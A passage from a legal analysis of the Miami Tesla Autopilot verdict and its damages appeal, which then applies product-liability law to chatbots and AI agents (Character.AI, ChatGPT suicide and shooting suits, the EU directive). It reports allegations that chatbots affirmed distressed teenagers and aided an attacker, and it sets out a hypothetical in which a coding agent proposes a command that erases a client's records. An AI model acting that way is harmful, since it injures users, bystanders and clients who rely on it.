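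McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover his. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs lose whatever part of his share the settlement did not cover, although the punitive damages, if upheld, would exceed that loss.

Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant." The two sides disagree about which compensation figure to use:

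- If it is Tesla's share, the limit is 3 × $42.57 million = $127.71 million, and the court must cut the $200 million award.
- If it is the whole loss, the limit is 3 × $129 million = $387 million, and the award stands.

Tesla argues that the plaintiffs were "awarded" only the amount in the judgment. It says basing the cap on the whole loss would allow absurd results. A company 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also cites a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with compensation after the reduction for fault. The court's approach favors Tesla, although the case did not involve interpreting the cap.

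After the verdict, Tesla said the two sides had agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs said the agreement referred to all the compensatory damages. In its motion, Tesla also says the plaintiffs gave up any attempt to prove that one of Florida's higher caps applied. If so, the multiple is three, but the dispute over which damages to multiply remains.

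Tesla has also asked for larger cuts. It argues that due process under the U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes. It also wants the total compensation reduced to $69 million, noting that the jury awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested.

| Possible outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
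| Judgment as it stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| No punitive damages, total loss cut to $69m | $22.77m | $0 | $22.77m |

### Why *Banner* threatens the punitive damages

Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, Florida courts require a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom thought a jury could find that Tesla met this standard because the NTSB had recommended limiting where driver-assistance systems could operate, and Tesla was able to do so but chose not to.

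In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. His estate made much the same complaints about geofencing, driver monitoring and warnings. The court barred the estate from seeking punitive damages because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. *Banner* matters in federal court because judges there must normally follow Florida's appeals courts on questions of Florida law, unless they have good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree.

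Bloom wrote that *Banner* was different because it concerned permission to add a claim for punitive damages, and its record apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it. Tesla replies that the *Banner* court ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, and that evidence too weak to start a punitive claim cannot be enough to win one. It adds that Bloom later barred the plaintiffs from using the NTSB's conclusions, Tesla's marketing or its handling of the crash data to justify punitive damages.

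*Banner* does not require a federal court to reach the same result on different evidence, and the plaintiffs can cite Tesla's record of McGee's repeated lockouts as specific evidence. But Tesla warned drivers, repeatedly locked McGee out and followed what most of the industry was doing. That conduct is hard to equate with manslaughter, even if the design was defective.

### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). In July 2026, the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit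 the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That alone does not rule out punitive damages, since a company can be a third at fault for a death and still have acted recklessly. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify them.

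The liability finding against Tesla should be harder to overturn, because appeals courts rarely reject a jury's findings on causation. But Tesla argues that no one can tell from the verdict which theory the jurors accepted, and that under Eleventh Circuit precedent one unsupported theory is enough to require a new trial. If Tesla is right, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict because their braking theory was weak, even though they might have won on geofencing alone.

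Tesla also says the trial was unfair. Before the trial, Bloom had found no bad faith by Tesla, but jurors still heard days of testimony suggesting that it had hidden crash data. She eventually ruled that the data dispute could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the dispute showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings later told a reporter that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. She was a witness, not a juror, but her comment gives Tesla a good reason to ask for a new trial.

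### Would such verdicts deter innovation?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding several more. They say that if a reckless driver's misuse of any new feature can lead to a nine-figure verdict, carmakers will leave such features out and more people will die.

This argument is strongest against the braking theory. If a company is liable because its experimental software detected a hazard that the brakes were never designed to handle, it has a reason to collect less data. The argument is much weaker against liability for leaving out geofencing and week-long suspensions, because these are safety innovations too, and liability encourages companies to add them. Cadillac already had geofencing, and Tesla later adopted week-long suspensions. The argument also assumes that Autopilot made driving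 safer overall, which the plaintiffs disputed. It is fairer to criticize the size and unpredictability of the punitive award, since a company can insure against or plan for $43 million more easily than $243 million.

### Does it matter that the victims were bystanders?

In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla in the first American trial over a fatal crash allegedly involving Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway near Los Angeles at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree, killing him and seriously injuring two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The passengers were as blameless as Benavides Leon and Angulo, so having innocent victims is not enough to win a case. The evidence was different, however. Lee's passengers claimed the car had suddenly steered off the road, Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on, and the jury found no manufacturing defect. In Miami, nobody disputed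 that Autopilot was steering, and the plaintiffs challenged the design of a system that had worked as Tesla intended.

The law does treat an injured bystander differently from an injured driver in some ways. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have reduced his award, leaving Tesla to pay a third of his losses. Under a rule Florida adopted in 2023, a driver who is more than half responsible for his own injuries recovers nothing, but a bystander in the same crash can still collect Tesla's share.

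Bystanders have a weaker case than drivers when the complaint is about advertising. In February 2023 Genesis Mendoza died when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck blocking a lane of a California freeway. His brother Caleb, a passenger, was seriously injured. IT之家 reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let their lawyers pursue a claim that Tesla had fraudulently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. As the driver, Mendoza could have relied on Tesla's claims, but the Miami victims had no such connection to the company. Tesla settled the Mendoza case in 2026 on confidential terms before a jury could hear it. It had settled a case over a pedestrian's death that June.

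## What do the crash cases suggest for chatbots, AI agents and other systems?

Companies that sell chatbots and AI agents also rely on people to supervise them. They tell users to check a chatbot's answers, or to approve an agent's commands before it runs them. Much of the reasoning about inattentive drivers applies to inattentive users. It is less certain that courts will treat the software as a product, or hold its developer responsible for what a user decides to do.

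### What carries over

Tesla told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a similar warning, and it may not protect a developer who could foresee that people would stop checking. Users who have approved hundreds of an AI agent's harmless commands are as prone to automation complacency as drivers. The notice still has some value, since McGee bore the other two thirds of the fault.

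A developer can build a limit into a system or only state it. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways, but the software let McGee use it elsewhere. OpenAI's terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Such a rule does little unless the company checks ages or contacts parents. Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, later banned under-18s from open-ended chat, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs can cite such a ban to show that the restriction was feasible, much as the Miami plaintiffs cited Tesla's week-long suspensions.

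Marketing affects what users expect. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also criticize OpenAI for rating its app suitable for children aged 12 or 13 and up. Under the consumer-expectations test, a private plaintiff could use these statements as evidence of what an ordinary parent expected.

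Logs can show what a company knew. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week, JURIST reports. That makes the general risk foreseeable, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of those people worse. Records about one user can be more damaging. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for a stalking victim alleges that a human reviewer at OpenAI restored the stalker's deactivated account despite the chat logs. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which is also brought against people who lend a car to a drunk driver.

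### *Garcia* and the product question

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She brought strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. She also brought negligence claims, alleging that the company had been careless in its design and warnings and had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16.

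In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. She had to assume the allegations were true, so she ruled only that they were legally sufficient (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

Character Technologies argued that it provided a service rather than a product, which would have defeated the strict liability claims. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway cited failed suits over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But she also cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed.

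Conway made the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, including its lack of age checks, its lack of a way to report problems and its human mannerisms, but not for complaints about ideas or expressions within the app. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a lawyers' commentary on Mondaq, describes the product question as having "remained open." That understates the ruling, although other courts do not have to follow it.

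The line is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to the way a chatbot talks. Developers train a model to produce some kinds of sentences and avoid others, so a chatbot that encourages despair has a problem with both its design and its words. Cars rarely raise this difficulty. Nobody in the Miami case argued that Autopilot's steering was protected speech, but Character Technologies did argue that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the company could still raise the defense later.

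The negligence claims did not depend on the product question. Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent someone's suicide unless the defendant had custody of that person. Conway relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. It was enough to allege that the company knew of the danger before releasing the app.

The rule on unread warnings that hampered the Miami plaintiffs did not stop Garcia at this stage. It was enough for her complaint to allege that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger, without showing that she habitually read warnings.

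The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. The court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The companies also agreed to settle similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like Conway's might give plaintiffs false hope, and the settlement left that possibility untested.

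### *Raine* and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *Complaint* for the family alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death.

Pleading negligence as well as product liability protects the Raines if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. A California judge made a similar decision in the state's coordinated social media litigation, throwing out the product liability claims in October 2023 but letting negligence proceed, according to a 2024 *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*.

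OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Tesla made a similar argument about McGee. The Raines can answer that any misuse was foreseeable, since it is easy to anticipate that a distressed teenager will confide in a chatbot.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* and 11 other suits into the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it (San Francisco County Superior Court, *Order re Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Murphy paused all 12 suits until a trial judge took over. Combining them did not settle whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was careless. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the new judge to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot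 harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families were still fighting OpenAI in court on December 1, 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### Showing a safer design for a trained model

The Miami plaintiffs could describe their alternative design, geofencing, in a sentence. But a chatbot's behavior comes from training on enormous amounts of text, and engineers can't trace a harmful reply to a line of code. A plaintiff who can only say that the company should have trained a better model will struggle under the risk-utility test.

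Features around the model are easier to point to. The lawyers who asked for coordination list ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like empathy, tendency to affirm users' emotions and habit of prolonging conversations. OpenAI could have switched off the memory without retraining the model. The Raines make an even simpler comparison, alleging that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This resembles the argument that Tesla's software already used map data to limit speed.

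OpenAI could answer that self-harm is harder to recognize than a copied song lyric, and that cutting off a desperate person can also do harm. Both problems are real, like the phantom braking that worries carmakers, but developers can measure them by running a proposed filter on thousands of old conversations and counting how often it would have intervened, rightly or wrongly. Volvo did something similar for emergency braking when it simulated the Tempe crash.

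Nobody can replay the user's side of the conversation. A different reply would have led Adam to write something else, and the conversation might have gone in any direction. Tesla raised the same objection to Moore's week-long suspensions, and Judge Bloom left the question to the jury.

### When the user decides to do harm

McGee did not mean to hit anyone, whereas many of the chatbot cases involve a deliberate act by the user. Courts are more willing to treat a deliberate act as the sole legal cause. Foreseeability still matters, because a company cannot easily blame a user for doing what made its design dangerous.

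OpenAI relies on this point in defending a suit by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument is weaker where the company had already noticed a warning sign. After the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, seven families sued OpenAI for supplying a defective product and for negligently failing to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public (2026)). Another 30 people who were at the school sued in September (Bond (2026)). To win on the failure-to-report claim, plaintiffs would not have to show that a safer model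 was possible, but a court would have to accept that a chatbot company owes a duty to strangers whom its users threaten. Such a duty could also lead companies to report many harmless people to the police.

Two lawsuits over ChatGPT show how a user's claim can differ from a bystander's. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit blames ChatGPT for her death, and a federal suit blames it for his. Both allege strict liability and negligence, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Adams was a bystander, like Naibel Benavides Leon, but Soelberg was the user, and his own conduct could reduce any award to his estate.

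### Harm without physical injury, and the European rules

Product liability developed to deal with physical injury and property damage, so it easily covers the deaths described above. American courts are more reluctant to compensate purely psychological harm, which may make it harder for two plaintiffs who say ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis to recover damages (Tech Justice Law (2026)). Under the economic loss rule, courts also usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses in tort and leave them to contract law.

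The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, answers some of these questions by expressly making software a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so European courts, like Conway, may have to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of the product.

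Liability under the directive does not require carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

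The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm and the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. It also forbids reducing a manufacturer's liability to the victim because a third party contributed to the harm. On the Miami figures, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the full $129 million in compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

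### A computer driver or a defective product?

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law should primarily govern liability once software makes the decisions. *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman, proposes treating an automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable for any breach.

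The strongest argument for the proposal is its simplicity. If a robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's wrist, the cyclist would have to prove the same facts as in a suit against a human driver. A design-defect suit would require experts, access to the software and evidence of a safer alternative, which could cost more than the cyclist's damages. The proposal would also work when the developer has not sold the car. In Tempe, Herzberg's family could have argued that a careful driver would have seen her in time, without having to explain why the software kept reclassifying her.

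Mark Geistfeld, also a law professor, relies mainly on product liability. The best argument for his view is that a mistake by one car reflects a design shared by the whole fleet, so courts should judge how the fleet performs. Software that halves road deaths will still cause some crashes that any careful human would have avoided, and the computer-driver rule would make the manufacturer pay for each one. The human standard can also be too lenient, because lidar can detect a pedestrian whom no human could see. Geistfeld argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a manufacturer should not be liable for the crashes that remain if it has tested the system adequately and told buyers about the risk, for instance by disclosing the cost of insuring the car. It would still be strictly liable if a bug made the system malfunction.

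For ordinary traffic accidents, Widen and Koopman have the better argument. It is not very unfair to make a manufacturer pay for its cars' bad driving when human drivers already pay for theirs, and Widen and Koopman's proposal leaves product liability available for flaws that a comparison with a human driver would miss. Geistfeld's approach suits chatbots better, because there is no settled standard for how a careful person would act as a friend to a million teenagers. An exception is a chatbot that poses as a professional. Setzer talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, and there is already a legal standard of care for therapists.

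### An agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a developer makes a coding agent that asks for approval before running each command. While tidying a client's system, the agent proposes a command that would erase all the customer records. The user has already approved 60 harmless commands that morning and approves this one without reading it. Restoring the records costs $200,000.

In the first case, which resembles Tempe, the user is the developer's employee, and the developer is using its own agent to maintain the client's system. The developer has not sold the agent, so the client would rely on negligence or on its contract. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the employee and 40% on the developer, the developer would owe the full $200,000, with $80,000 for its own carelessness and $120,000 for the employee's, even if it fired the employee. The contract matters more than the percentages because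 it may cap what the client can recover.

Now the user is a freelance consultant who pays for the agent, and the client has hired the consultant. This resembles the Miami case. If fault is divided in the same percentages, in a state where each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $80,000 and the client must seek the rest from the consultant. The client now has to prove that the developer was negligent or that the agent was defective.

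The evidence against the developer could be strong. Suppose users approve 10 million deletions a year, one in a million destroys something valuable, and the average loss is $200,000. The expected loss is $2 million a year. Saving a copy before every deletion, at five cents each, would cost $500,000 a year, so the precaution is justified under both Hand's formula and the risk-utility test. If the developer's logs show that users typically approve commands within two seconds, it can hardly claim that it expected them to read carefully. Careless approval would be foreseeable, so the consultant's click probably does not break the chain of causation.

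The client could still lose, because a court might treat the agent as a service, which would leave only a negligence claim. The economic loss rule could also defeat both claims, since nobody was hurt and courts have disagreed about whether erased data counts as damaged property. The new European directive would not help a business that lost professional records, though it could help someone whose family photos the agent erased. Applying Widen and Koopman's idea from driving would make the carelessness easy to show, because a competent human contractor would have copied the data first.

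An AI agent can also harm strangers during testing, before anyone buys it. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's October 2026 suit includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Negligence is the more natural claim for anyone injured in such a test because the agent, like Uber's prototype, has not been sold.
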